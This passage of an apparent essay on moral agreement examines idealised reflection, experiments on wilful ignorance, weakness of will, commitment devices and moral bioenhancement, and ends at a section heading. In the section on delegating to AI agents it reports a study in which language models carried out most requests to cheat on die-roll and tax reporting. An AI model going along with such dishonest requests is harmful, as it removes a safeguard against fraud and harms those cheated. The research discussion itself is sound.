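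More sophisticated subjectivists say that what is good for you to pursue is what an idealised version of you, who was better informed and had thought for longer, would prefer. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people who disagree now would agree once idealised. If there were one objectively correct way to idealise a person, subjectivists would be relying on the kind of objective standard they set out to avoid. If instead each person idealises in the way she now favours, too many choices remain open, including how much weight to give her intuitions against the simplicity of a theory and how far from her present views she is willing to end up.

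Two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted only to maximise happiness, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best. Shared human preferences are a poor guide to most of these experiences because nobody has had them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching this agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

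Subjectivism is said to make the gap between morality and desire much smaller. This is clearly true of the simple version, but less clearly true of the idealised one. What I would want after a million years of thought may not motivate me today, and telling me that I would want it doesn't change that. So an idealising subjectivist can face much the same problem as a realist, except that what fails to motivate her is what her idealised self would want rather than the moral facts.

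### Would the correct view be alien, and would people avoid it?

The argument depends heavily on the claim that a true morality would be alien, which Moorhouse and MacAskill defend only briefly. *Alienation and meta-ethics* describes an extreme case. On some versions of realism, what we ought to do could be "fully and forever alien" from anything a human cares about. We might be obliged, for example, to make as much helium as possible. But if people can learn moral truths only by testing theories against their considered judgements, nobody could have good evidence for a theory that conflicts with all of those judgements. Still, ordinary judgements can have strange implications when people apply them consistently. Almost everyone thinks that suffering is bad, and that belief can easily lead to worrying about the suffering of software. A true morality therefore seems more likely to be strange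 in places than alien throughout.

Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves mention a realist view on which people might find the truth attractive. Perhaps goodness is a property of some conscious experiences, and having such an experience inclines a person to believe that it is good. People who looked only for what felt best might then be drawn towards what is best. But they warn that human minds might be unable to have the very best experiences, much as a bat could not learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat.

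How strange a moral conclusion seems is also separate from how much it demands. The idea that people should give half their income to the poor is familiar, but few people do it. Treating digital minds decently is a much odder cause, yet a very rich society might be able to do it at little cost. People who dislike a conclusion because of what they would have to give up will resist it however familiar it is, so the dilemma would partly remain even if the correct morality turned out to be rather ordinary but demanding.

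The prediction that people will avoid the truth also requires a stronger internalism than most internalists defend. Their view guarantees only that people who accept a moral conclusion will have some motive to act on it, and nobody would avoid the truth to escape a very faint motive. People might avoid it to escape guilt, but externalists can predict guilt too. Externalism allows that people who know what is right may be unmoved, but it does not predict that most of them will be. Under realism, then, the dilemma shows only that a strong motive is not guaranteed, not that people would lack one.

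Avoidance also differs from the other failures because it happens before people agree. If we assume that everyone has come to hold the correct moral view, we also assume that nobody succeeded in avoiding it. A person can avoid a conclusion on purpose only if she has some idea of what it would be, but a vague suspicion may be enough. A rich man who expects ethics to cost him money can stay away from the whole subject without knowing which argument would have persuaded him.

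People who agree on a moral principle can still avoid learning whether their own actions violate it. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes facts about which norms apply from facts about what one's actions do. A frequent flyer may accept that needless greenhouse gas emissions are wrong, yet read about more efficient planes and other polluters and never look up what his own flights emit. He shares everyone else's moral belief and may be quite willing to act on it, but he has arranged not to know that it applies to him.

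### Experiments on chosen ignorance

Economists and psychologists have studied this kind of avoidance in the laboratory, mostly with variations on one experiment. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked one participant, the dictator, to choose between two options that set the payments for himself and for an anonymous recipient, who had no say. There were two possible sets of payments.

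| Option | Dictator receives | Recipient receives if their interests conflict | Recipient receives if their interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the baseline version, the dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, and 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that a stranger would get four dollars more. In the other version, they saw their own payments but not the recipient's. They knew that their interests were equally likely to conflict or agree with the recipient's, and they could click a button for free to find out which. 44% did not click, and 86% of those chose A. Of all the dictators whose interests did conflict with the recipient's, including those who had not clicked, only 37% chose B.

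A dictator who has not clicked can defend choosing A. As far as he knows, the recipient will get $3 on average from either option, and A pays him a dollar more. His failure to click is harder to explain, since someone who cared about the recipient would want to know. Dana and colleagues suggested that much of the fairness in such experiments is "illusory", because people want to avoid seeming selfish more than they want a fair result. Spiekermann, drawing on work with Arne Weiss, offers a kinder reading in which some people may sincerely think that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. They would then be obeying a norm that lets them avoid the sacrifice by not finding out.

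Dictators might stay ignorant only because clicking a button takes effort. To test this, Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, one revealing the recipient's payments and one not, so that knowing and not knowing took equal effort. They also made sure the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Of their dictators, 53% chose not to know, and when interests conflicted, 22% chose B, compared with 78% in the baseline. The study had only 27 dictators, but the pattern has held up. A meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. It found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and that altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when people received the information automatically.

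Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found that ignorance rates ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 published studies that used the original game. People avoid information less when it costs less or when being fair costs less. In one of Grossman's experiments, far fewer participants stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively than when ignorance was the default, and fewer still when the information would appear unless they declined it. Researchers have also found no effect in some settings, including Norwegian samples and some donation experiments, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

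### Excuses and inattention

These results show that many people do not look, but the reason is more disputed. People who haven't looked tend to pick the option that pays them more, so generosity would fall even if they simply weren't paying attention. The economists Christine Exley and Judd Kessler tested this in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023) by adding versions of the game in which ignorance could not help people look good to themselves or others. With 6,421 participants, they found that concern for image caused some of the avoidance, but much less than one might have expected. In an earlier analysis, they estimated that 66% to 81% of the avoidance remained without that concern. Laziness, confusion, and a wish to avoid bad news or awkward trade-offs seemed to account for some of the rest.

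In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) had the same online participants divide money in three situations. Participants declined to look 22.5% of the time when dividing money between themselves and a charity. They declined 20.4% of the time when choosing between a fair and an efficient split for two charities, where they had nothing to gain from an excuse. When one option was better for the charities, so that there was also no hard choice to avoid, they still declined 13.5% of the time.

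tho Pesch and colleagues compared each person's choices to estimate why participants ignored information when their own money was at stake. About a third of this ignorance came from people who ignored the information in all three situations, which looks like inattention. Another 19% came from people who ignored it whenever there was a trade-off to make. People who ignored it only when their own money was at stake accounted for 41%, but many of them were just as selfish when they had the information, and so hardly needed an excuse. Those in this group who were generous when they had the information accounted for only 21% of the total. They tended to be moderately generous by temperament, between those who always gave and those who never did. The percentages are approximate because they rely on motives inferred from patterns of choice.

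How much an AI adviser could do about avoidance depends on how many people are inattentive and how many want an excuse. An adviser that mentioned the relevant fact at the right moment would reach the inattentive, and Grossman's results on defaults suggest that it would reach many of them. Someone who wants an excuse can tell the adviser to keep quiet. The adviser's effect also depends on why that person wants one. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes fear of looking bad to others, a belief that the norm is less binding when facts are unclear, and the expectation of guilt. An adviser consulted in private might ease the fear of looking bad, since nobody else would know what the user had learned, but it wouldn't remove the expectation of guilt. Vu suggests that moralising threatens people's self-image and encourages them to look away, though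 researchers have yet to test this systematically. Vu also suggests that it may work better to make the ethical option the default or to talk about the good someone could do.

All these participants avoided a fact about someone's payment, with a few dollars at stake. Other experiments come closer to showing people avoid a moral truth. Spiekermann describes one by James Konow, in which pairs of people each stuffed ten envelopes and the experimenter arbitrarily credited one of them with more money per envelope. The better-paid person then divided their joint earnings and kept 59% on average. Next, the same person divided money between two strangers who had done the same work at the same unequal rates. Of those whose choices the experimenters could interpret, 39% gave more to the better-paid stranger, although they gained nothing by it. People who had not first divided money for themselves split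 the strangers' money equally. Some of the first group seem to have persuaded themselves of a principle that suited them and then applied it to the strangers.

Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez found something similar when one person could propose an even split of $10, an $8 to $2 split in their own favour, or a coin toss between the two. The coin toss was considered fair by 81% of proposers and 51% of recipients. The stakes were again tiny, but both experiments suggest that self-interest can keep people from agreeing on what is right even when they have the same facts and the question is simple.

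### Three ways to decline an adviser's conclusions

Advanced AI could make moral ignorance much harder to excuse. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people each running billions of simulations in which copies of themselves reflect for millions of years from different starting points. Someone could then find out what she would conclude if she thought about ethics for as long as it took. They see at least three ways, apart from selfishness, in which she might decline to be guided by that conclusion.

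She might limit what the adviser may question. Politicians today pick advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, but seldom ask whether that outlook is mistaken. A devout person could ask an AI what her religion requires in a new situation, and an environmentalist could ask how to protect the most forest, without letting it question the faith or the value of forests. Such people would get excellent advice and become much better at what they were already doing, but they might agree with everyone who shared their starting point and no one else.

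Or she might let the reflection run freely and want nothing to do with the person it produces. Moorhouse and MacAskill refer to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who imagines a fully informed version of himself as something like a mind the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, a pattern of light bouncing between tiny machines, and says that the appeal is a bit like happiness but that he can't understand it yet. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but the being tells him gravely that this would be a terrible mistake. He asks whether it has seen something precious that he can't see, or has merely turned into an alien descended from him.

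Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it would help much for the idealised self to explain its reasons, because an argument that would persuade someone after millions of years with a better mind might not persuade her now. They compare it to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

Finally, she might have no interest in the result of ethical reflection. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but you strongly suspect that after countless years of earnest thought you would want to spend the money differently, perhaps because you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special importance. Most people would still buy the present. They need not think the reflection would go wrong, or be tempted to do something they think is worse. They want to give something to a person they love, and that has little to do with what they would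 think after all that reflection.

People could know exactly what their reflective selves would conclude and still not be motivated by it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect, without citing a survey, that most people today would think such reflection senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their idealised selves undesirably alien. In support, they note that people don't generally act as if they were profoundly ignorant about morality and eager to learn. People have things they like, including power, and want more of them. Superintelligent advice alone is no reason to expect that to change.

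### When it is reasonable to decline

Not every refusal is a failure of character. Carlsmith is sympathetic to subjectivism, and he starts from cases where deferring to a better-informed self looks right. One man is devoted to a puppy that is really an unconscious robot, and would stop worrying about its happiness if he knew. Another is about to buy a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. But suppose a novel with no false statements or bad logic regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her, and that she would then think it had opened her eyes. Does she have to count that change as a discovery about what she should value now?

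Carlsmith answers that if there is no independent moral truth, nothing outside her settles which changes are insights and which are damage. She cannot settle it by asking which process her idealised self would approve of, because someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might approve of the brainwashing. More information does not always help either, because the order in which she reads the books and has the experiences may affect what she comes to value. Carlsmith does not conclude that she should ignore advice. He would readily listen to a version of himself who had seen far more of the world and could still explain what it saw, but he trusts such an adviser less as it becomes harder to understand. He thinks the decision to trust the advice is still hers, and that she is not obliged to value something just because she would come to value it.

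A realist will be less convinced, because she thinks the adviser may have discovered something true. If it has, refusing to listen is more like refusing to hear a diagnosis. But a moral adviser's record is much harder to check than a doctor's, and a user may be unable to tell an AI that has discovered a surprising moral truth from one that is merely very persuasive. Caution is therefore reasonable for a realist too, at least until people can tell the two apart, and it is most reasonable when the adviser recommends something drastic and irreversible.

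Choosing not to know something can even protect a good motive. Grossman and Hua mention experiments in which some participants chose not to see their own payments, apparently so that they would not be tempted to stop being generous. The behaviour is rare and easily disappears when the wording or the incentives change, but people do something similar outside the laboratory, as when a friend agrees to help before asking how long it will take.

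Some refusals are harder to defend than others. Spiekermann argues that people have an obligation to find things out when doing so is easy and would let them act better, and that this obligation is moral because of what their ignorance does to others. Someone who buys the birthday present against advice forgoes some good she might have done, but little enough that most moral views forgive it. An owner of a million digital workers who forbids his adviser to discuss whether they suffer can also say that he prefers his own values to those of a stranger he might become. But any harm from his refusal would fall on the workers, and he could easily ask the question.

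## Weakness of will and the tools against it

People who reach a moral conclusion and are willing to be guided by it may still fail to act on it. The engineer, for instance, may conclude that giving away a tenth of her income is the best use of the money, and still not have set up the payment a year later. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or *akrasia*, a Greek word for a lack of self-control.

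Weakness of will, in the traditional sense, means freely doing one thing while judging that another would be better overall. So people can agree on what morality requires and fail to do it without being weak-willed. Someone might judge that morality requires her to give money away, but that keeping it is better once she counts everything that matters to her. If she keeps it, she is doing what she thinks best.

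### From Socrates to Davidson

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that weakness of will ever happens. He argues that nobody who knows, or even believes, that a better course is open to him will carry on with a worse one. In his view, people who seem to do so have misjudged, because nearby pleasures look bigger than they are, as nearby objects do. The cure would be skill in measuring pleasures correctly. If Socrates were right, people would need only an adviser who measured accurately and whom they believed.

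Aristotle replies in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that this plainly conflicts with what we see people do, but he keeps part of it. Someone who is asleep, mad or drunk can have knowledge without using it. A drunk man can recite Empedocles without taking in what he is saying, and a man with a strong desire can say "I shouldn't" in the same way. Aristotle also separates impetuous people, who act before they have thought, from weak people, who think the matter through but don't act on their conclusion. His account fits lapses caused by rage or lust better than it fits long procrastination, such as putting off a form for a year.

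R. M. Hare came close to Socrates' position in the twentieth century. He held that someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something will do it if she can, so anyone who fails either could not help it or did not really make the judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) cites J. L. Austin against this view. Austin imagines taking two portions of a dessert that was cut into one portion per diner. He does so without snatching or losing control, and writes that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse."

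Donald Davidson's 1970 paper on the subject has shaped most later work. He was sure that weakness of will exists, but he also found two principles attractive that appear to rule it out. Together they make three claims, which in simplified form are:

1. If someone wants to do one thing more than another, and believes she is free to do either, she will do the first if she intentionally does either of them.
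2. If someone judges that one thing would be better to do than another, she wants to do it more.
3. People sometimes intentionally do one thing while judging that, all things considered, another would be better.

The link between judging and wanting is a much stronger form of internalism than the views that guarantee only some motive, because it requires people to have a stronger desire for the option they judge better. Together with the link between wanting and doing, it seems to imply that people always do what they judge best, which would make weakness of will impossible.

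Davidson's solution distinguishes the unconditional judgement that giving is better than keeping the money from the judgement that giving is better "all things considered", meaning in the light of all the reasons a person has considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with Hercule Poirot, who may think that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it. According to Davidson, the weak-willed person similarly judges that her reasons taken together favour giving, but never reaches the unconditional judgement that giving is better. Since the second principle concerns only unconditional judgements, the three claims are consistent. She does not contradict herself, but she is irrational because she breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which requires people to do whatever all their available reasons favour.

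Most later philosophers think this leaves out the clearest cases. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." He has gone beyond weighing the evidence to reach a verdict and is acting against it, which Davidson's principles do not allow. The natural conclusion is that the link between judging and wanting holds only roughly. Alfred Mele, for instance, argues that a reward close at hand can move people out of proportion to the value they place on it when they reflect.

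### Giving up a resolution

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that the debate had been about the wrong thing, because ordinary people call someone weak-willed when she gives up her intentions too easily, whatever she judges best at the time. The clearest cases involve resolutions, which are intentions people form to overcome a reluctance they expect to feel later. For example, a man might resolve on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday because he knows he will feel lazy when the time comes. He is weak-willed if he then stays at home out of laziness, which the resolution was meant to overcome, but not if he stays at home because he broke his leg that morning.

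Holton has since moved away from the claim about ordinary usage. Holton and May ran their own experiments and concluded, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, that people apply the phrase to a loose cluster of cases and that several factors affect whether they do. But the two failures are still different, and someone can show either without the other. Alison McIntyre compares a person who breaks a resolution while still thinking she ought to keep it with one who conveniently decides that it was never such a good idea. McIntyre thinks the first is usually more rational, because she at least stays clear about her reasons.

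McIntyre's comparison also matters for moral agreement. If a million people resolve to give and then don't, but admit that they should have, they still agree about what is right. If they instead convince themselves that they didn't need to give, their failure of will becomes a moral disagreement. Lasting agreement therefore depends partly on people being able to admit such failures rather than excuse them.

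Breaking a resolution can also be the right thing to do, and a tool that made everyone keep their resolutions would prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses Nomy Arpaly's example of Emily, who has always thought that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. Whenever she reviews her decision, she discounts the fact that she is unhappy and not well suited to the work. If she quits on impulse one day, she acts against her own judgement, but for better reasons than those she based it on.

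### When the nearer reward wins

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that resolutions fail at predictable moments because people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward gains value slowly while it is far off and very fast just before it arrives. In a simple version, a reward of *A* units that is *D* days away is worth *A*/(1 + *D*) now. Suppose someone can have 50 units on a certain day or 100 units two days later. Ten days before the smaller reward is due, the two are worth about 4.5 and 7.7 units, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. On the day itself, they are worth 50 and about 33 units, so the person takes the smaller one.

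| Days until the smaller reward | Value now of 50 units | Value now of 100 units two days later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 | 50 | 33.3 |

Ten days ahead, she prefers to wait for the larger reward. One day ahead she is indifferent, and on the day itself she takes the smaller one, though only the date has changed. Discounting alone does not cause this reversal. If she reduced a reward's value by 10% for each day of delay, the later reward would always be worth 1.62 times the earlier one, and she would never switch.

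The same arithmetic applies to the engineer if the money is worth 50 units to her and she values the help it would give two days later at 100 units. She prefers to give when the gift is ten days off, but not when the day comes. She could therefore sincerely intend, every day for a year, to give in ten days' time and never do it.

Ainslie thinks people can defend themselves against weakness of will by treating one choice as a sign of how they will make all similar choices to come. Suppose a person must choose every three days between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, and believes that whatever she does today she will also do the next six times. The seven smaller rewards together are worth 84.2 units to her now and the seven larger ones 86.4, so she waits. A personal rule can work in this way without anyone to enforce it. A single exception "just this once" can do so much damage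 because it makes her prediction about later choices less believable.

The model explains why people make plans they will not want to keep, and why they might pay in advance to remove an option. It does not explain Sam's case. The formula contains preferences but no judgements, so it leaves open whether the engineer still thinks on the day that giving is better. If her judgement changed with her preference, she has changed her mind and is not akratic in Davidson's sense, though Holton could still call her weak. If her judgement stayed the same, the formula shows why the money attracts her so strongly but not why she acts against her judgement.

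The model also does not cover people who care too little. Someone who values the help at 20 units instead of 100 prefers to keep the money however far ahead she decides. Ten days ahead, the money is worth 4.5 units to her and the help 1.5. On the day, they are worth 50 and 6.7. Her preferences never reverse, so she has no earlier, better preference to protect.

### How far intentions change behaviour

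Psychologists have measured how much behaviour changes when intentions do. Surveys alone cannot show this, because people who intend to exercise may differ in many other ways from those who don't. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, give the average difference between the groups as 0.66 standard deviations (*d* = 0.66) for intentions and 0.36 for behaviour. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 75% of the treated people had stronger intentions than the average person in the comparison group, but only about 64% scored higher than that person on behaviour.

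Two later meta-analyses cover narrower topics. In 2012, Rhodes and Dickau combined 11 experiments on physical activity and found that a change of 0.45 in intentions produced a change of 0.15 in behaviour. In 2016, McDermott and colleagues combined 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating and found that a change of 0.64 in intentions produced a change of 0.41 in behaviour. Behaviour changed less than intentions in every analysis, but the size of the gap varied a good deal.

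Because *d* compares averages and does not count failed intentions, these figures do not mean that half of all intentions fail. Weakness of will also does not account for the whole shortfall. Webb and Sheeran found that intentions changed behaviour less when people had little control over it, when it was habitual, and when researchers measured it more than about eleven weeks later. Some behaviour also seems to have changed without any change in intention. In 15 further experiments that barely affected intentions, behaviour still changed by *d* = 0.20.

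The experiments on exercise and diet also concern things that people do largely for their own benefit. Giving to strangers could be harder, because the giver gets so little back. More encouragingly, people with strong moral norms act on their intentions more reliably than others do, according to some of the evidence in Conner and Norman's review. In one study, intentions also correlated more strongly with behaviour among people whose intentions held steady (0.60) than among those whose intentions wavered (0.27). Strong intentions seem to work mostly because they last, take priority and conflict less with a person's other plans. If so, moral agreement would change behaviour more when people settle on a view and keep it than when they are briefly convinced. It would take more direct experiments to find out how people behave after an argument, or an AI, has changed their moral opinions.

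### Plans and commitment devices

One quick remedy is a plan that names a moment and an action, which psychologists call an implementation intention. "If it is Sunday and I have finished breakfast, I will open the bank's website" helps the engineer more than "I will give soon". An early synthesis of 94 tests found an average effect of 0.65. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer combined 642 tests in 2024 and found a smaller average, which The Behavioral Scientist's online guide *implementation intentions* gives as 0.36 for all outcomes and 0.27 for behaviour. One correction for journals' tendency to publish successes lowers the overall figure to 0.15, which is still worthwhile for a minute's effort. But the plans worked better for people who were already highly motivated to reach the goal, so they help most with the last step and cannot replace the earlier ones.

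People are free to ignore their plans. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), people commit themselves to a course of action when they make backing out impossible or attach a penalty to it, which is what a commitment device does. By this standard, the "voluntary, revocable" pledges of Anthropic's founders are resolutions rather than commitments, though breaking them might somewhat damage the founders' reputations.

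Much of the recent work on such devices concerns apps that block social media or limit time on a phone. *SwitchTube* (2026), which presents one of these apps, describes a user who does not trust her future self to keep to her goal, so she has the software enforce it. Earlier studies it cites found that stricter tools generally cut screen time more, and that users also think they do. A tool that is easy to override may enforce very little, but people may not install one they can never override. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most people picture self-control as resisting a temptation at the moment it strikes, but research suggests that arranging one's life in advance seems to work better. People who appear to have great willpower may just have habits that keep temptation away.

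### Handing the decision to an AI agent

An AI agent that manages the engineer's money could remove most of the obstacles between her decision and the gift. She would tell it once to give a tenth of her income, and it would find a charity, fill in the form and send the money each month. If forgetfulness and paperwork were what stopped her, she would now be a donor. The agent could also hold her to a choice she made in advance, but only if it did not ask her to confirm on the day, when 50 units outweigh 33.3.

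An agent that always obeys its user's latest instruction is convenient, but it is not a commitment device, because to bind her it must sometimes refuse her. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that such devices are useful only if people use them, and that users may find ways round them. Refusal can also harm the user, for example if she loses her job and the agent keeps sending away a tenth of her income. Holton's account suggests why it is hard to program an agent to refuse only when it should. Whether someone has given up a resolution too easily depends on whether it was reasonable to give it up, and no simple description of her behaviour settles that. Binding also makes mistakes harder to correct. If Alice had locked in her gifts to the food bank, she could not have redirected them when she learned of a better use.

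The same agent will order the kitchen just as quickly, since it can carry out a bad wish as readily as a good one. Some experiments suggest that people ask a machine for things they would not do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn a few cents more by lying. When people reported ten rolls themselves, 95% reported them all honestly. About 75% were honest when they had to give a program explicit rules for what to report, and about half were when they chose example data to train it on. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

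The dial exaggerates the fall in honesty a little, because every setting except the fully honest one counted as at least partial cheating, but the result held when the researchers used a continuous measure. The pattern resembles the experiments on chosen ignorance, since someone who turns a dial towards profit does not have to tell anyone to lie and can leave the method to the machine.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language. In the die-roll task, participants asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents, and in a tax-reporting task they asked for only slightly more. Human agents carried out between about a quarter and two fifths of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. These models were from 2023 and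 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may behave differently. But the result suggests that delegating to a machine can remove a safeguard against temptation, because an employee might refuse a request to cheat that an obedient machine would carry out.

Delegation has also made people more cooperative. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, put 460 people into groups of four and gave each person 40 tokens. Each group had to contribute 80 tokens to a common fund over ten rounds, and if it fell short, everyone had a 50% chance of losing whatever they had kept. Some participants chose their contribution in each round, while others programmed an agent in advance and could not change it during the game. Those who programmed agents contributed in more of the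 rounds. Terrucha and colleagues link this to commitment, since these participants had to settle on a strategy before they could see anyone else being selfish.

When players could choose among five amounts, however, significantly fewer groups reached the target with agents than when playing for themselves, where 91% did. Contributing also didn't have to leave a player worse off, because one who paid a fair share and reached the target could expect to keep as much, on average, as one in a group where nobody paid. Together, the two experiments suggest that an agent's actions reflect whichever motive its user had when she gave the instructions. At that moment, Köbis's participants had a chance of easy profit, and Terrucha's had a goal they shared with three other people.

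A person who binds herself to do right may also attract people who have not bound themselves. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models this with a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Some players are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra 3 units of satisfaction when both sides cooperate and so prefer to cooperate if they think the other player is at least 50% likely to do so. When fewer than half of the players are conditional cooperators and nobody can tell who they are, everyone defects. A "moral AI" that visibly cannot defect solves this problem, because a conditional cooperator who meets its user will cooperate.

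But selfish players see the commitment too, and take 5 from a user who cannot respond. Ao and Wu assume that preferences which earn more become more common over time, so conditional cooperators become rarer, and in the end nobody uses the moral AI. If people may refuse to deal with anyone whose AI has no such limits, there is an equilibrium in which everybody adopts the moral AI, including selfish players, and the disadvantage disappears. This is only a model, and real preferences need not spread according to income. Still, it gives people with a good but fragile will a reason to be careful about whom they make binding promises to.

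### Changing the person

People might strengthen a weak motive instead of arranging the world around it. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu are the best-known advocates of moral bioenhancement, which means using drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods to improve moral dispositions. They single out altruism and the sense of justice. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, whereas modern technology lets a few people harm everyone. They also claim that harming is far easier than helping. Anyone with a car could kill several people on the way to work, but hardly anyone has a daily chance to save as many. They think education is probably not enough, because even a tiny malevolent minority could one day end worthwhile life on Earth.

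Their argument mostly concerns people who want to do harm, and such people do not suffer from weakness of will. It applies less directly to the engineer. If a treatment strengthened her sympathy or weakened her impulses, she might do more of what she already thinks best. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, which discusses one possible method, defends freely chosen treatment as a way for people to act on their own moral judgements. It predicts that such stimulation will shift some moral decisions but not others. Persson and Savulescu conceded early on that biomedical treatment of moral dispositions was possible "only to a very small extent".

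John Harris objects that this would take away the freedom to do wrong, which he values. In Harris (2010), *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, he quotes Milton's God, who made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". He calls the gap between knowing the good and doing it "a region entirely inhabited by freedom", and argues that a person who cannot do wrong deserves no credit for doing right. He favors making people better through upbringing, education and better reasoning, partly because he thinks prejudices such as racism depend on false beliefs that evidence can correct. He also doubts that a drug could weaken bad aversions without weakening good ones, such as our horror at someone who tortures the innocent.

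Persson and Savulescu reply with a dilemma. If people can be free even when causes fully determine what they do, a treatment that causes them to do what they think good more often leaves them as free as a naturally virtuous person. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines their choices, no treatment could be completely effective, and people could still do wrong. This reply seems right for a treatment that someone chooses for herself. It is less convincing for one that other people impose, because the objection there is to who made the change, not to whether causes determine her actions. William Simkulet calls imposed treatment moral compulsion rather than enhancement.

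Even if enhancement did reduce people's freedom somewhat, the interests of the victims of wrongdoing would matter too. Persson and Savulescu imagine a "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only the atrocious ones. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) argues that this would leave people extensive freedom and that preventing harm justifies the loss of the rest. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (Pugh, 2017) explores a version of Harris's objection that might withstand this example, but finds that its defenders still have to explain why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than people's doing right.

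An artificial moral adviser is a gentler proposal. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe one that would apply its user's own principles impartially and consistently. Other writers propose a system that asks questions, as Socrates did, and leaves the conclusions to the user. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports the criticism that moral values shift with experience and culture, so an adviser should encourage reflection rather than give verdicts. Either kind could show the engineer that she is not living up to her own principles. Unless Socrates was right that people who know what is good will do it, she may also need the adviser to help her plan, remind her of her decision or hold her to it.

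### Would someone who cares little choose to care more?

All these tools work only if someone chooses to use them, and people with no wish to do right have no moral reason to want one. An amoralist offered a pill that would make him care about doing right would see it only as a pill that makes him spend money on strangers. He might still take it to please his wife or to get a job, but then his motive would not be moral.

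The engineer is in a better position if she is weak-willed. She already prefers to give when the day is far off, so a device that binds her to giving gets her what she wants at the time she chooses it. By the earlier figures, giving is worth 3.1 units more to her than keeping the money when both are ten days away, so she will accept any device whose burden on her is smaller than that. She has to choose the device only once, and she can do so while the temptation is weak.

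For someone who cares too little, the main loss comes from giving, not from using the device. Suppose the woman who values the help at 20 units is offered a treatment that would make her value it at 100 and therefore, with some planning, give. She will judge the offer by her present values, and by those values giving is a loss. A second-order wish, a desire to be someone who cares more, might persuade her. If the gift would fall due ten days from now, she expects to lose 3 units by it, so a second-order wish worth 4 would be enough. If it fell due today, she would lose 43.3, and the same wish would be too weak.

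A weak wish to care more can therefore suffice if the choice comes early, costs little and is hard to undo. This makes the circularity less discouraging than it sounds, but the example involves only one modest gift and very steep discounting. If she discounted the future less steeply, an early decision would look almost as expensive as a late one. A rich man who expects the treatment to make him give away half his fortune has much more to lose. He might agree to a series of small changes, each of which made the next more attractive, but he could stop at any point, and he might never begin if he foresaw where they led. People could also use the same technology to make themselves care less, for instance to avoid paying for something.

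Persson and Savulescu hold that safe and effective moral enhancement, if anyone develops it, should be compulsory. This avoids the circle because the amoralist's consent would be unnecessary. But unenhanced legislators would still have to want such a law enough to pass it, and to decide which motives everyone should have.

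## What people do after their moral opinions change

Ethics professors hold stricter views than other academics on some moral questions, but they mostly don't act differently on those questions, which suggests that moral opinions don't strongly shape behaviour. Experiments that try to change people's opinions and then track what they do have found more evidence of an effect, though mostly for actions that require little sacrifice.

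### Ethicists and their colleagues

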